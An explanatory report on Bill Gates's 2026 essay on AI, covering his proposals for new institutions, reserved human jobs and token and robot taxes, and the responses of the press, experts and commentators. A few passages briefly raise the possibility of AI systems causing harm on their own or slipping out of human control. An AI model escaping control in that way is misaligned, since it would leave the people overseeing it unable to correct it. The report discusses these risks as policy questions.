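# How Bill Gates's August 2026 essay on AI, robot taxes and "Human Reserved" jobs was received

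## What did Gates propose?

"The turbulent AI era is here. The choices we make now are critical" is an essay about artificial intelligence by Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft and chairs the Gates Foundation. Gates published it on 26 August 2026 on his personal website, Gates Notes, where it also appears under the shorter title *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. He argues that AI will take over much of the work people now do for pay, that it also brings serious dangers, and that the world has no plan for either. He proposes creating new national and international institutions, reserving some kinds of work for people, and taxing AI and robots. Newspapers, commentators, AI experts and politicians in the United States, Europe, Russia and Singapore discussed these ideas over the following weeks.

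The essay is 5,784 words long, according to *Three Takeaways From Bill Gates's 5,784-Word Warning on AI* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026). It was published early on a Wednesday morning, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Fortune had an advance copy, and Eleanor Pringle's summary for the magazine, *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (2026), was out by 3:02 a.m. Eastern time.

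Not all readers saw the same text. The Italian publisher ESTE issued a complete translation, *L'era turbolenta dell'AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali*. The American columnist Stu Bykofsky's website carried an abridged English version, *Guest essay*, which omits several of the qualifications Gates attached to his ideas.

### Why Gates thinks this time is different

Gates bases his argument on a comparison between AI and earlier changes in work. When Americans moved from farms to offices, he writes, the change took generations, and the new jobs needed human thinking. AI can substitute for that thinking, and it spreads faster than earlier machines. The personal computer took about twenty years to change office work because developers had to write software, prices had to fall and people had to learn to use the machines. AI runs on devices people already own and takes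 instructions in ordinary language. Gates therefore expects AI to affect law, customer service, medicine, software and manufacturing within about a decade. He says some new jobs will appear, but without the right policies they will be far fewer than the jobs that exist today.

Gates bases this argument on the nature of the technology. He doesn't forecast unemployment or estimate how many jobs will be lost. A reader who thinks AI will be more like the personal computer has little reason to accept the more drastic remedies. Gates seems to know this, since he spends some time on why people underestimate AI. He says they remember its silly mistakes and draw the wrong historical analogies.

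He also discloses that he still has money in the technology industry and works with Microsoft and other AI companies through the foundation. He writes that any profits will go to the foundation and that readers can decide for themselves whether the connection biases his view.

### The three risks

Gates puts job losses first. He compares them with those of the Great Depression, when US unemployment reached about 25% in 1933 and stayed in double digits for most of the following decade. It fell when demand and investment recovered. Gates writes that AI may not push unemployment that high, but that the jobs it removes will not return when the economy next improves. Entry-level and mid-level work is most exposed, and sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work are likely to be among the first affected. He offers limited evidence that this has begun, and he calls the effect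 so far modest. He links to a Stanford paper and reports that employment fell among young workers in exposed occupations, while their older colleagues kept their jobs.

Gates expects robots to come later, competing with people for some physical tasks in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade. In his account, competition between firms drives automation. When one company automates and cuts its prices, its rivals have to follow, and if established firms hold back, start-ups will automate instead. The largest change would come once AI makes almost no errors, because firms could then let it work unchecked.

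Gates's second heading covers the harm that people could do with AI, and perhaps the harm AI systems could do by themselves. He discusses fraud, deepfakes and surveillance, but dwells on cyberattacks and biological weapons. In both cases, the useful ability is hard to separate from the dangerous one. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software for engineers to repair can also find it for a criminal. Gates writes that attackers are gaining new abilities faster than defenders can fix vulnerabilities. He also writes that AI will strengthen those who already have power, such as governments with autonomous weapons. He spends only a few sentences on the possibility that people lose control of AI systems, and promises to return to it.

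The remaining risk is to children and human relationships. Gates recalls that he had few friends as a boy and had to work hard at social skills. He doubts he would have made the effort with an AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner. He thinks companions could be addictive because they are always available and never get angry. He admits that the research is thin and somewhat mixed. The main study he cites covered more than 1,100 users of AI companions. People with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to a chatbot for company, and those whose use was more intense and more emotionally personal felt worse. That result is consistent with his worry, but also with the simpler explanation that unhappy people use companions more. He raises a similar concern about schooling, citing a preliminary survey that linked heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking.

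The essay then discusses AI's benefits at length, though most headlines left this out. Gates expects AI to speed up research on medicines and clean energy, help small hospitals spot heart attacks, give poor farmers better advice than rich farmers get now, and reduce paperwork for families applying for public assistance. He considers getting these benefits to people as important as preventing the harms, partly for a political reason. He thinks that if the first thing AI does in most people's lives is take their job, those who already distrust it will reject it outright.

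### New institutions come first

The first of Gates's three proposals, and the one he considers most important, is a national and international framework for dealing with AI. He wants one because no existing institution was built for a technology that affects so many areas at once. He compares the task with the reorganisation of the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which was the largest since the Second World War and aimed to improve a single function, national security. AI affects national security too, but also employment, education, taxation, energy, elections, public health and the financial system, among other areas.

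Gates argues that each country would need a body that can set priorities across agencies, because individual departments may overlook risks outside their own fields. A labour ministry may understand what is happening to workers but miss the security risks, and an economic regulator may understand market concentration but know nothing about the effects on teenagers. Without such a body, Gates writes, an AI-enabled attack could succeed because nobody thought it was their job to stop it.

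Gates wants governments to build an international organisation at the same time as national bodies, which he argues would not be enough on their own. The Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body* quotes him as writing that countries "will still be exposed to risks that cross borders". The international organisation would borrow from nuclear weapons inspections, international aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer.

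As a first step, Gates suggests that national leaders meet regularly with economists, technologists, labour experts, business leaders and workers to find out where existing institutions are failing. He also says the countries that host the leading AI developers, or control important parts of the supply chain, should begin meeting now to agree on shared norms. AI companies may offer solutions, but he believes that in a democracy elected officials and the public should make the decisions.

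Gates acknowledges that governments move slowly, that politics is polarised within and between countries, that the United States and China will need to cooperate to some extent, and that the whole thing will take years. He would probably support a credible global plan to slow AI down, but he does not expect one. He is less specific about what the new bodies would do. The essay contains no licensing rule, no test that an AI model must pass before release and no penalty for a company that ignores the rules. His first-ranked proposal is therefore closer to a call to begin designing institutions than to a detailed plan. That may be part of the reason the other two proposals, which are easier to picture, attracted so much attention.

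Those two proposals also address only one of Gates's three risks, the loss of work. For cyberattacks, biological weapons and children's attachment to chatbots, he relies on the institutions and proposes no separate measures.

### Work that stays with people

"Human Reserved" is Gates's name for things that society decides only people should do, even when machines could do them. He compares it to a nature reserve, land we could build on but choose not to because the loss would be too great. The idea comes from the care his father received before dying of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. In the later stages, paid caregivers looked after him day and night, and they knew when he was hungry even if he could not tell them. Gates thinks a robot could not have done that work and should not have.

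Gates gives two kinds of reasons for reserving jobs for humans. The first is economic, since letting machines into an occupation may displace many people who cannot easily change jobs. His example is a 55-year-old who has spent a whole career in construction and can't be expected to find fulfilment working in an elder care facility. The second is about what people owe one another. Gates sees no technical obstacle to a robot telling a patient that a disease is incurable, but he thinks a robot should not do it.

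These reasons would justify protecting different jobs for different lengths of time. The construction worker needs protection until retirement, but that argument does not obviously extend to a 20-year-old who has yet to choose a trade. The objection to a robot delivering a diagnosis would apply indefinitely. Gates does not separate the cases this clearly, but he says that the set of reserved jobs will change over time, and that countries should consider reserving some jobs now and introducing AI gradually, over years or decades. In education and mental health care, he imagines people staying in charge and using AI to do more. He also expects countries to reserve different jobs. Some may insist on human carers for old people, while Japan, with a shrinking workforce, might welcome robots.

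Gates does not present these proposals as finished policy. In the English text quoted by The National (2026), he calls Human Reserved "an example of the kinds of ideas we'll need to consider". He then lists questions he cannot answer: who decides what to reserve and by what criteria, what stops companies from evading the rules and using robots anyway, and what happens to trade when one country lets robots make a product and another does not. He wants the answers worked out publicly as part of the transition plan. Gates's abridged *Guest essay* omits these questions, so anyone who relied on it saw a firmer proposal than the one in the full essay.

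### Taxes on tokens and robots

Gates's last proposal is for governments to tax AI tokens and robots. He has supported some form of this idea since 2017, when he suggested a robot tax. In the essay, he links to an explanation of tokens by the chipmaker Nvidia instead of defining them himself. The New York Times called a token "a basic unit of AI computing" in an interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026).

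A token is a small piece of text or other data. Before a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT processes a sentence, software splits the sentence into tokens and gives each one a number. A short, common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word is several. The model uses these numbers to generate its answer one token at a time, with a new calculation for each. If a company uses a model to process a customer's 3,000-token complaint and generate a 500-token reply, the company has used 3,500 tokens.

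Each of those tokens takes computing work, so developers' machines already count them, and developers commonly charge businesses per million tokens. A government could therefore tax tokens, charging either a fixed sum per token or a percentage of the price. Some customers pay a flat subscription instead. On the day the essay came out, Axios (2026) reported that Google Cloud was adding pay-as-you-go billing to a business product that already had per-seat subscriptions. The seller processes the tokens under either arrangement and can count them.

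Gates wants the tax to slow the move away from human labour "a little", because he thinks the tax system now favours machines over employees, and to raise money for retraining and a stronger safety net. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, also reproduced his conditions. The tax would have to be targeted so that it did not hold back purely beneficial uses, such as cheaper medicine and education. The money should go to those who need it most: workers who lose their jobs to AI and robots, people whose hours or wages fall, and the places where the losses are concentrated. Gates concedes to his critics that the tax is not the most efficient policy in an economist's sense, but he thinks a richer society will be able to afford "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed".

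Gates says the tax is only part of a wise response to AI. The abridged version omits that sentence too.

Gates does not say how the tax would be "targeted". A token count shows how much AI somebody used, but not whether they used it to explain a prescription or to replace a call centre, so a tax on only the second use would need separate information about purpose. Robots have no common unit like the token, and Gates does not define which machines would count. He also does not give a rate or say whether the developer or the customer would pay. GeekWire described the proposal on its podcast as a tax on both the use and the purchase of AI and robots, which is a reasonable reading but more specific than anything Gates wrote.

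### What Gates said beside the essay

Gates gave several interviews to accompany publication, and much of what people later attributed to the essay comes from them. The New York Times had spoken to him for an hour the week before, and GeekWire also interviewed him. On 26 August Axios published two pieces about AI and a third about his past association with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, all from an interview with him, and Reuters published its own interview the same day. He also recorded a conversation with CNN's Anderson Cooper to air that evening, according to *Bill Gates Calls for Major Limits on AI Development* (2026), a CNN story published by NBC Palm Springs. By 31 August some audiences were hearing the ideas secondhand, as in WBUR's *Bill Gates' big warning on AI* (2026), where the guest was Ina Fried, the Axios correspondent who had interviewed him.

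In the essay, Gates writes that AI could be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented" or "the worst source of injustice", depending on what people do. He was gloomier in conversation, calling the chance of a net negative outcome on the current course "very high", according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026).

He was also more definite about Human Reserved. He divided it into permanent and temporary protection, and named childcare and jury service as things people are better suited to do, according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026). He also said in the interviews that 40% of jobs was the most he could imagine reserving.

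Gates's interviews differ most from his essay on the regulation of AI models. He told GeekWire that any model able to design new molecules, and so perhaps a new disease, should face mandatory monitoring, including models that developers give away free. He told the New York Times that he would debate anyone who opposed compulsory reviews of such systems. In Reuters' *Bill Gates, alarmed by AI, has policy ideas he wants to discuss* (2026), he said that China might agree to restrict the release of potentially dangerous models if the United States did so first. He hoped to raise his proposals with Xi Jinping on a trip tentatively set for November. The essay has no such rule for models, though it mentions nuclear inspections as one pattern for an international body.

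## Did Gates ask for AI to be slowed down?

In the essay, Gates did not propose slowing AI development, although several outlets reported that he had. He wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to do so but did not expect one. He did propose slowing the replacement of workers by machines, and he wanted governments to act faster.

News stories about "slowing AI" tend to confuse slower development with slower adoption. Slower development would mean that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic take longer to build more powerful models. Slower adoption would mean that employers take longer to give people's work to the models and robots they can already buy. One can happen without the other. If every developer stopped training new models, a bank could still replace its loan officers with existing ones, and a law keeping robots out of nursing homes would not stop anyone from training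 a better model. The pace of government is separate from both, and a government would have to act quickly to slow either.

### Slower development

CNN made the boldest claim about development in the headline of Chris Isidore's story, *Bill Gates proposes major limits on AI development*, which ran the day Gates published the essay. Local television stations republished the story on their websites, and Slashdot, a technology discussion site, reposted it under the same headline.

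Isidore did not report any proposal by Gates to limit AI development. He described two of Gates's ideas, taxing AI and robots and reserving some work for people, and both concern how employers use AI. He left out the new national and international institutions, the part of the essay most likely to one day restrict what developers build. But he did quote Gates directly on slowing AI down. If someone had "a credible plan for slowing down AI advances globally", Gates wrote, "I would likely support it." Gates added that he does not think this will happen, because the geopolitical and economic incentives to go at full speed are too strong.

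Gates doesn't say what such a plan would contain, ask anyone to write one, or include it among his three proposals. A reader can fairly conclude that he would welcome slower development, but not that he proposed it. "Limits" is a broader word than "slowing", and CNN may have been thinking of its own interview, in which Gates told Anderson Cooper he was shocked that the criteria for reviewing models, and the actions to minimise their harms, were "completely missing". Compulsory reviews would be a limit in a sense, but Gates made this complaint in the interview and did not turn it into a proposal in the essay.

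The website of Good Morning America, the ABC breakfast programme, confused slowing AI's development with slowing its adoption. It introduced the token tax as one of "several ways of slowing the advances of the technology", then quoted Gates's claim that the taxes would "slow the rush away from human labor". A heavy enough token tax might slow development by reducing what developers earn and can spend on new models, but Gates doesn't make that argument. He expects the tax to slow the rush away from human labor only "a little", and ABC's quotation ends just before those words.

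The Chinese technology outlet LeiTech wrote that Gates now "hopes AI will develop at a slower pace" and had "begun to hit the brakes". "Hopes" is a reasonable word for Gates's sentence about a credible plan. The second claim has less support, since LeiTech's examples were again the robot tax and the reserved jobs.

On 15 September, nearly three weeks after the essay, the Russian newspaper AiF published *Билл Гейтс выступил за умышленное замедление развития технологий ИИ* (2026), which means that Gates supported deliberately slowing the development of AI technology. According to the article's milder summary, he was calling on people to assess in advance the consequences and threats of adopting AI so rapidly. That is a request to prepare for AI's adoption rather than to slow its development. Such an assessment might lead to a slowdown, or to better safeguards at the same speed.

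The headline over Gates's abridged *Guest essay* on Stu Bykofsky's website overstates his position by saying he demands "restraints on AI". The abridgement also omits the best evidence of that position, the sentence about a credible plan, which is the only one in which he directly considers slowing development.

The abridgement keeps a passage that helps explain why Gates stops short of asking for a slowdown. He writes that he has always wished innovation could happen faster, but that AI has made his feelings "more complicated". He would like the benefits to come quickly and the problems as late as possible, but they are arriving together. In his Axios interview, he complained that "the good stuff is moving a bit slowly", while the bad stuff, apart from robots, was imminent. A general slowdown would delay the problems, but also benefits he wants sooner, such as better diagnoses and farming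 advice.

Slowing only the harmful part of AI is harder because developers have not managed to separate it from the rest, a point Gates makes about cyberattacks. A government can be more selective once people are using the technology. It could allow AI to help a doctor read a scan, for example, and still require a person to deliver the diagnosis. This may be why the measures Gates describes most concretely deal with the use of AI and not its development, though he does not give this reason.

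Gates also mentions stopping AI entirely, but he doesn't seem to want that. He writes that without solutions, some groups will push to stop both development and deployment. The remark follows a sentence about local worries over the energy and water that data centres need. It reads as a warning to leaders about the backlash they can expect if they do nothing.

### Slower adoption

Other outlets were more careful about what Gates wanted to slow, and their descriptions all concerned employers' decisions. In *Bill Gates wants jobs reserved for humans amid AI boom*, Cody Combs (2026) of The National described the tax as a way to "slow the speed at which firms are replacing people with machines". Pringle's headline for Fortune was about deterring businesses from replacing humans. Axios wrote that governments may eventually need to stop machines from replacing people in some jobs, and noted that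 this would run against centuries of technological progress.

The New York Times was accurate too, but the summary above the version of its article in The Philadelphia Inquirer mentioned "new taxes and bans" without saying what Gates wanted to ban. A hurried reader could take this to mean bans on AI systems. The article itself explains that he wants to prohibit replacing people with AI in certain jobs, such as caregiving.

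The essay directly supports this reading, both in the tax and in the idea of reserving some jobs and phasing AI in slowly. Gates argues that people need time to adjust, and that those who need the most time have the least of it. His examples are an accounting worker replaced by a bot and a $20-an-hour worker replaced by a $10-an-hour robot. If their employers automate later, these workers have longer to retrain or find other work, even if AI models keep improving as fast as before.

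The two measures would slow adoption by very different amounts. A tax raises the cost of using a machine, but an employer who would save a great deal by automating will pay the tax and automate anyway. The tax is most likely to deter employers whose savings would be small, which fits Gates's "a little". A rule that only people may do a job would keep machines out however much an employer could save. The National's summary mentions only the tax and omits "a little", so it makes the tax sound stronger than Gates did, although the headline does mention the reserved jobs.

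Gates returned to the speed of automation a month later, in an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. According to The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026), he reasoned that cost savings cannot dictate how fast organisations automate. Windows Central's *Bill Gates says robots that take your job should pay taxes too* quotes his earlier argument for the robot tax, in which he said people should be willing to raise taxes "and even slow down the speed". He was talking about a robot replacing a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work, so he meant the speed of automation. He had therefore defended slower adoption for years before he wrote anything favourable about slower development.

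How much slowing would be worthwhile depends partly on how many jobs are at risk, which ZeroHedge, an American financial blog, exaggerated. Its headline used "most" where Gates wrote "Many jobs will disappear forever." "Most" means more than half, and Gates does not give a proportion. He says unemployment may stay below its Depression peak, which is hard to reconcile with most jobs disappearing for good unless new ones replaced them, and he expects far fewer new jobs than that. ZeroHedge's word does resemble Gates's earlier claim, also referred to in the Windows Central headline, that AI will replace humans "for most things". But a job usually consists of many tasks, and a machine can take over most tasks in the economy while people keep jobs made up of the rest.

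### Faster government

Gizmodo's headline, *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI*, continues with a quotation from Gates that seems to suggest the opposite: "We Do Not Have the Luxury of Moving Slowly". Someone who saw only this headline and CNN's might think Gates had called for AI to be both sped up and slowed down on the same day.

In the essay, the sentence is about governments. Gates then says the place to start is a process for building the right institutions, before disruption forces governments "into crisis mode". Gizmodo's article makes this clear only in its last paragraph, which explains that he wants planning to move as swiftly as the technology. The article is also careful to attribute calls for a pause or slowdown in building the most advanced models to other people, and it says competition between companies and between the United States and China has drowned out such proposals.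 It then quotes Gates's sentence about a credible plan, along with his doubts.

The National changed the wording slightly in the body of its story, reporting that governments do not have the luxury of "slowing down" in dealing with AI's possible harms. This correctly refers to governments, but it suggests that they are already moving at a good pace and must maintain it, while Gates complains that they have hardly begun. The Washington Examiner avoided the problem by leading with the proposed global body, which is closer to the essay's order of priorities.

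Wanting governments to move faster is consistent with wanting slower adoption. Gates expects the new framework to take years to build, and until it exists, there may be nobody with the authority to decide which jobs to protect or how quickly to let machines do them. Slower development would also help by giving governments longer to build the institutions before more capable models arrive.

### Why "slow down" may still be a fair reading

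Gates came closer to CNN's version of his views when he talked to reporters. He told GeekWire that for years people in AI had named dangerous points at which the industry would stop and think hard before continuing. These points included making biological weapons or cyberattacks easier, building machines that people come to depend on emotionally, eliminating large numbers of jobs, and losing control of the technology. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said. He was complaining that developers had not slowed down when they had said they would. The New York Times reported that this was one of his reasons for speaking out now, and that another was that recent improvements in AI had far exceeded his expectations.

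Gates also told GeekWire that most people in the industry will say they might slow down if everybody else did. All the companies might prefer a slower race, but one that slows alone risks losing customers and investors to its rivals. A government can change this by imposing the same rule on every competitor at once, and Gates said that government intervention was one way out. He thinks developers are passing their own warning signs, doubts that they can stop by themselves, and wants governments to step in, so it isn't a big leap to conclude that he wants AI slowed down.

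He went on to describe an intervention narrower than that, compulsory monitoring of models that can design new molecules. The rule would also have to stop companies from copying a model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. He also criticised the US government's voluntary testing scheme for having no clear threshold and no set action when a model crosses it. If the action were to hold a model back until its developer fixed it, some releases would come later, but models that passed would come out almost as quickly as before. Monitoring how people use a model need not delay the training of the next one.

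The better evidence for the "slow down" reading is still the sentence in the essay. Someone who would support a slowdown if anyone could arrange one is in favour of a slowdown. Gates expects no global slowdown because, he says, countries and companies have too much to gain from going fast. He does not say there that a slowdown would be a bad idea.

Gates was much less favourable to a slowdown in 2023. That spring, Elon Musk and more than a thousand AI experts signed an open letter demanding a pause in the development of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's new model. According to TechCentral, Gates responded that a pause would not "solve the challenges" and that it was hard to understand how one could work globally. The following month, Fortune (2023) reported that he had also said that "you definitely want the good guys to have strong A.I.", and that stopping them would guarantee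 they did not get it.

By 2026 Gates still doubted that a global slowdown could be arranged, but he had become willing to support one. The change may be smaller than it looks, because his remark about the good guys is an argument against a pause that only some developers would observe, while the plan he says he would likely support is global and would have to be credible. If it held back everyone, the good guys would not fall behind. CNN could have accurately reported that Gates would now back a worldwide slowdown but does not expect one, which was news given what he had said three years earlier.

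## What did AI experts, the industry and the US government answer?

The AI experts who answered Gates mostly agreed that the risks were real but disputed what to do about them. AI companies, investors and the Trump administration appear not to have answered him.

Oren Etzioni, a computer science professor at the University of Washington, gave the fullest reply. He was the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was funded by Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft with Gates. Etzioni wrote a column for GeekWire the week the essay came out. He is also the expert in Bill Hutchinson's ABC News story (2026), *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*, so the two articles present one expert's criticism.

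### What Etzioni accepted and rejected

Etzioni thinks Gates has described the problem correctly. He writes that AI hurts young workers first, and that taxes on wages pay for the safety net those workers will need. He cites Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. A year earlier the gap was 15%. The Stanford researchers see no widespread displacement across the economy, and US unemployment was 4.1% in July. Etzioni concludes that the damage comes from jobs employers never advertise, not from layoffs. The figures are compatible with that, but they don't show whether the gap came from reduced hiring or from layoffs.

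He says he would sign the robot tax "tomorrow" and send back the other two proposals. His detailed verdicts are more mixed than that.

Etzioni supports the robot tax because an employer pays payroll tax on a worker every year but can deduct the whole cost of a robot in the first year. He rejects the token tax, which Gates presents as part of the same proposal, because he thinks counting tokens measures how much work a computer does, not whether anybody lost a job. A class learning calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens continuously, while a model that replaces a 40-person customer centre might use relatively few. Tokens also get cheaper quickly, and Etzioni cites a fall from $20 to seven cents per million tokens, for the same level of performance, in about two years. People can also avoid the tax by running models on their own laptops or on servers in a country that doesn't charge it. He told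 Hutchinson that a tax on American tokens might send customers to Chinese models.

Etzioni calls "Human Reserved" jobs Gates's best idea, but also his most privileged one. He agrees that some moments need a human being, such as telling a patient about an incurable disease. But he doesn't think workers' difficulty finding another job justifies protecting the one they have, since protection saves it only for a while and makes the service more expensive.

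Etzioni's main objection to reserving care work is that there aren't enough carers. Home health and personal care aides in the United States earn a median of $34,900 a year, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 765,000 openings a year through 2034. A third of home care aides are immigrants, and stricter immigration enforcement could reduce their number. If only people may do the work and there are too few of them, Etzioni writes, the families who can pay most will get the care, just as Gates's father had caregivers because someone could afford them.

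The Bureau's projection of 765,000 openings includes posts that workers leave as well as new ones, so it is better evidence that workers are hard to keep than that 765,000 households go without help. The objection is still serious for an American rule, but it is weaker against Gates's general idea, which lets each country choose its own reserved jobs.

Etzioni would rather pay for enough aides to cover the hours that need a person, and use machines for the rest. His example is Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old who lives alone in Washington State with an AI companion called ElliQ. It talks to her about eight times a day and encourages her to drink water and keep moving. Etzioni discloses that he sits on ElliQ's board, so he has an interest in one of the remedies. He could still be right about the shortage of carers, but one satisfied user is little evidence that ElliQ works.

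His alternative to the essay's proposals starts with Congress taxing labour and capital equally, which he says it could do in its next session. The money would pay for retraining and top up the wages of people who end up in worse-paid jobs. He would also build up the caregiving workforce. He first proposed this in WIRED nine years ago, arguing that displaced workers should move into care and that attracting them would take much better pay.

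He and Gates disagree most directly on this point. Gates doubts that a 55-year-old construction worker would find elder care fulfilling. Etzioni could reply that better pay would persuade many such workers, though probably not all. His wage top-up also assumes that displaced workers will find another job. If Gates is right that there will be far fewer jobs, many displaced workers will have no wage to top up.

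### Existing agencies or new ones

Etzioni opposes creating new institutions because, as Gates himself says, they will take years to build and the world needs to move quickly. The United States already has agencies with the authority to act. The Food and Drug Administration can rule on AI that diagnoses patients, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue AI-enabled fraud. If a bank refuses someone a mortgage because of a model's unexplained judgment, the banking regulator can remind the bank that this is prohibited.

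Hutchinson presents the objection a little differently, reporting that Etzioni said holding AI back until new policies and global agencies exist contradicts Gates's own call for speed. That would be a contradiction, but Gates doesn't propose making AI wait. He wants governments to start on the institutions now because they will take so long. Etzioni doesn't make this mistake in his column, where he ends by recommending that we use existing regulators "while somebody works on the ones we don't" have. So he objects less to creating new institutions than to relying on them first.

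He is persuasive about the cases he chooses. A regulator that already supervises mortgages doesn't need a new organisation above it to deal with an unfair mortgage decision. But each of his examples falls within one agency's field, and Gates is arguing about risks that cross several fields or belong to none. A model that could help somebody design a new disease is a harder case. In June Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government test their strongest models up to 30 days before public release. According to GeekWire's interview with Gates, the order specifically prevents the programme from becoming a licensing requirement. Testers who find a danger have no power under the programme to keep the model off the market.

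The testers' independence is also in doubt. The government's AI testing centre is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This weakens Etzioni's advice to rely on existing agencies. It also offers little support for Gates's proposed new national body, which would face pressure from the same White House unless Congress protected it by law.

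A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, suggests a compromise between the two men's positions. It would give an existing department new powers, which is quicker than building an institution and goes further than asking regulators to use the powers they have. The secretary of homeland security could order corrective action after a serious AI incident and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) discussed the bill and Gates's essay in the same September briefing.

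Congress created the Department of Homeland Security fourteen months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as part of the reorganisation that Gates uses as his comparison. A government can therefore build a large institution fairly quickly, but it took a catastrophe to prompt this one, and Gates wants his institution in place before the crisis.

Joanna Bryson, a scholar of AI governance, wrote a quick point-by-point reply, *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"* (2026), on her blog on 27 August after a journalist prompted her. She approves of new institutions but says they need financing, which Gates doesn't discuss. She also says that most countries have already started, and that pretending otherwise makes their work less effective.

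The essay partly supports her. Gates writes that there is no plan for entering the AI era, but he also mentions that Australia, Britain and Norway are introducing measures to protect children online, and that China restricts AI companions and forbids virtual partners for minors. These rules address particular harms, not the whole transition, so his statement can still be true. But a reader could easily conclude that governments have done almost nothing.

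Bryson also responds to Gates's wish for a credible plan to slow AI down. She suggests charging companies "a fortune" if they fail to make their products governable, maintainable and safe to use. One country could do this without waiting for a global agreement, and it would slow careless companies more than careful ones. Somebody would still have to decide what "governable" means and check whether products meet that standard.

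### Would a global body work?

The Washington Examiner, a conservative American publication, led with the proposed global body, while most other outlets led with jobs or taxes. Its headline left out the national bodies that Gates wants built at the same time. A month later, the paper's headline by Brady Knox (2026), *Bill Gates says AI could cause 'a billion deaths'*, was instead about the danger and the industry's "full speed ahead" approach.

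Gates names three models for the global body, which work quite differently. Nuclear inspectors visit sites to check that countries have not diverted material to weapons. They can look for a physical material, enriched uranium, which is scarce and hard to produce. In aviation, countries agree on common safety standards and each enforces them at home. They have a strong reason to comply because their airlines need to land abroad. Under the ozone agreements, governments phased out listed chemicals and restricted trade with countries that did not join.

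None of these three systems fits AI neatly. A trained model is a file that somebody can copy in minutes, so it would be easier for inspectors to watch the large data centres that train models than the models themselves. Shared standards would suit companies that want to sell abroad, but would do little to stop a government from building weapons in secret. Governments also couldn't phase out a short list of harmful models, because the same model can be useful to a hospital and to a criminal. Gates recognises some of this, since he says the new organisation would need parts of all three systems and more, but he doesn't say which parts.

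Etzioni concedes that an international body may work in the long term, but he cites the United Nations as a warning about bureaucracy. He doesn't explain why international regulation of AI would resemble the UN rather than aviation, where international rules work well.

*Bill Gates and AI Turbulence*, an analyst's critique published by Serious Insights, raises more specific objections by testing Gates's proposals against four possible futures. If a few companies come to control the best models and the computers that run them, those companies and their governments could capture the body meant to regulate them. If AI splits into national and regional systems with incompatible rules, a single institution would be hard to create, and its rules would be even harder to enforce. An institution built around one forecast might also be obsolete before it opens. The analyst agrees with Gates that governments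 need more capacity to coordinate, but recommends smaller, adaptable arrangements based on principles that would still apply if the technology changed.

Gates partly answers the worry about capture by saying he wants elected officials and the public, not AI companies, to make the decisions. But he wants the countries with the leading developers or key parts of the supply chain to start the talks, and their governments have the most to gain from favourable rules. Starting with them is practical, since no agreement would mean much without the United States and China, but the danger of capture remains.

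He concedes that it is fair to ask whether global institutions can handle enforcement, and answers only that the difficulty is a reason to start early. The objection that his proposals could become obsolete is less damaging, mainly because he has worked out so few details. His first step, regular meetings to find out where existing institutions are failing, would be useful in any of the four futures.

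### Gates as a messenger

Two days after the essay came out, Katherine Forrest and Scott Caravello discussed it on their podcast for the law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Bill Gates on the "Turbulent AI Era"*. Forrest said the essay was notable more for its author than for its content. Caravello added that similar warnings are common, but that Gates had spent years talking about AI's benefits.

The profits from the technology investments Gates disclosed will go to his foundation, which plans to spend its remaining $200 billion over the next two decades. This removes most of his personal gain, but the foundation will still have more to spend if technology companies do well. Gates emphasized AI's dangers, even though an investor might be expected to play them down, and a token tax would cost the companies he has invested in.

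Bryson suspects a subtler bias. She thinks Gates treats generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, as the only real AI. This would direct regulators to the products that lose money and away from the older systems that earn it. She also says his confidence that developers will soon fix AI's errors suits people who want to keep the valuations of generative AI companies high. Warning that a product will soon outthink people also makes it sound impressive. But she offers no evidence that this is why Gates wrote the essay, and someone who sincerely believed AI would soon be very powerful would write much the same thing.

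Gates told the New York Times that he might be a flawed messenger because of his wealth and his record as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive. In 2000 a federal court found that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly under him. Disclosures about his association with Jeffrey Epstein had also damaged his reputation, and he had pulled out of an AI conference in February. Gates argued that he was still well placed to speak because he is an insider who no longer runs a company for profit and has spent decades working on inequality. Etzioni also raised Gates's wealth, but only to criticize the Human Reserved proposal. These doubts about Gates matter more for his claims about what people say in private, which others have to take on trust, than for whether a model can help somebody make a virus, which doesn't depend on him.

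The most important of those claims is that people inside AI companies are very worried but keep quiet to protect fundraising. Gates told the New York Times that they warn one another not to endanger the next trillion dollars they are trying to raise. He told GeekWire something similar, that people who admit the downsides are told they are hurting the company's PR. He didn't name anyone who had said this, and the wording differed between the interviews, so he was probably summarizing several conversations. He also told GeekWire that everyone he knew at the top of the industry was worried except Elon Musk, which is odd because Musk signed the 2023 letter demanding a pause.

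Gates is right that companies seeking enormous investments have reason to keep quiet about AI's risks to avoid alarming investors, but not all of them have. In June, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told ABC News that the government should be able to block the release of unsafe AI in a narrow set of cases. That is a more specific restriction than any in Gates's essay. Gates knows Amodei is an exception, and complained to the New York Times that people attack the person who is most open about the risks.

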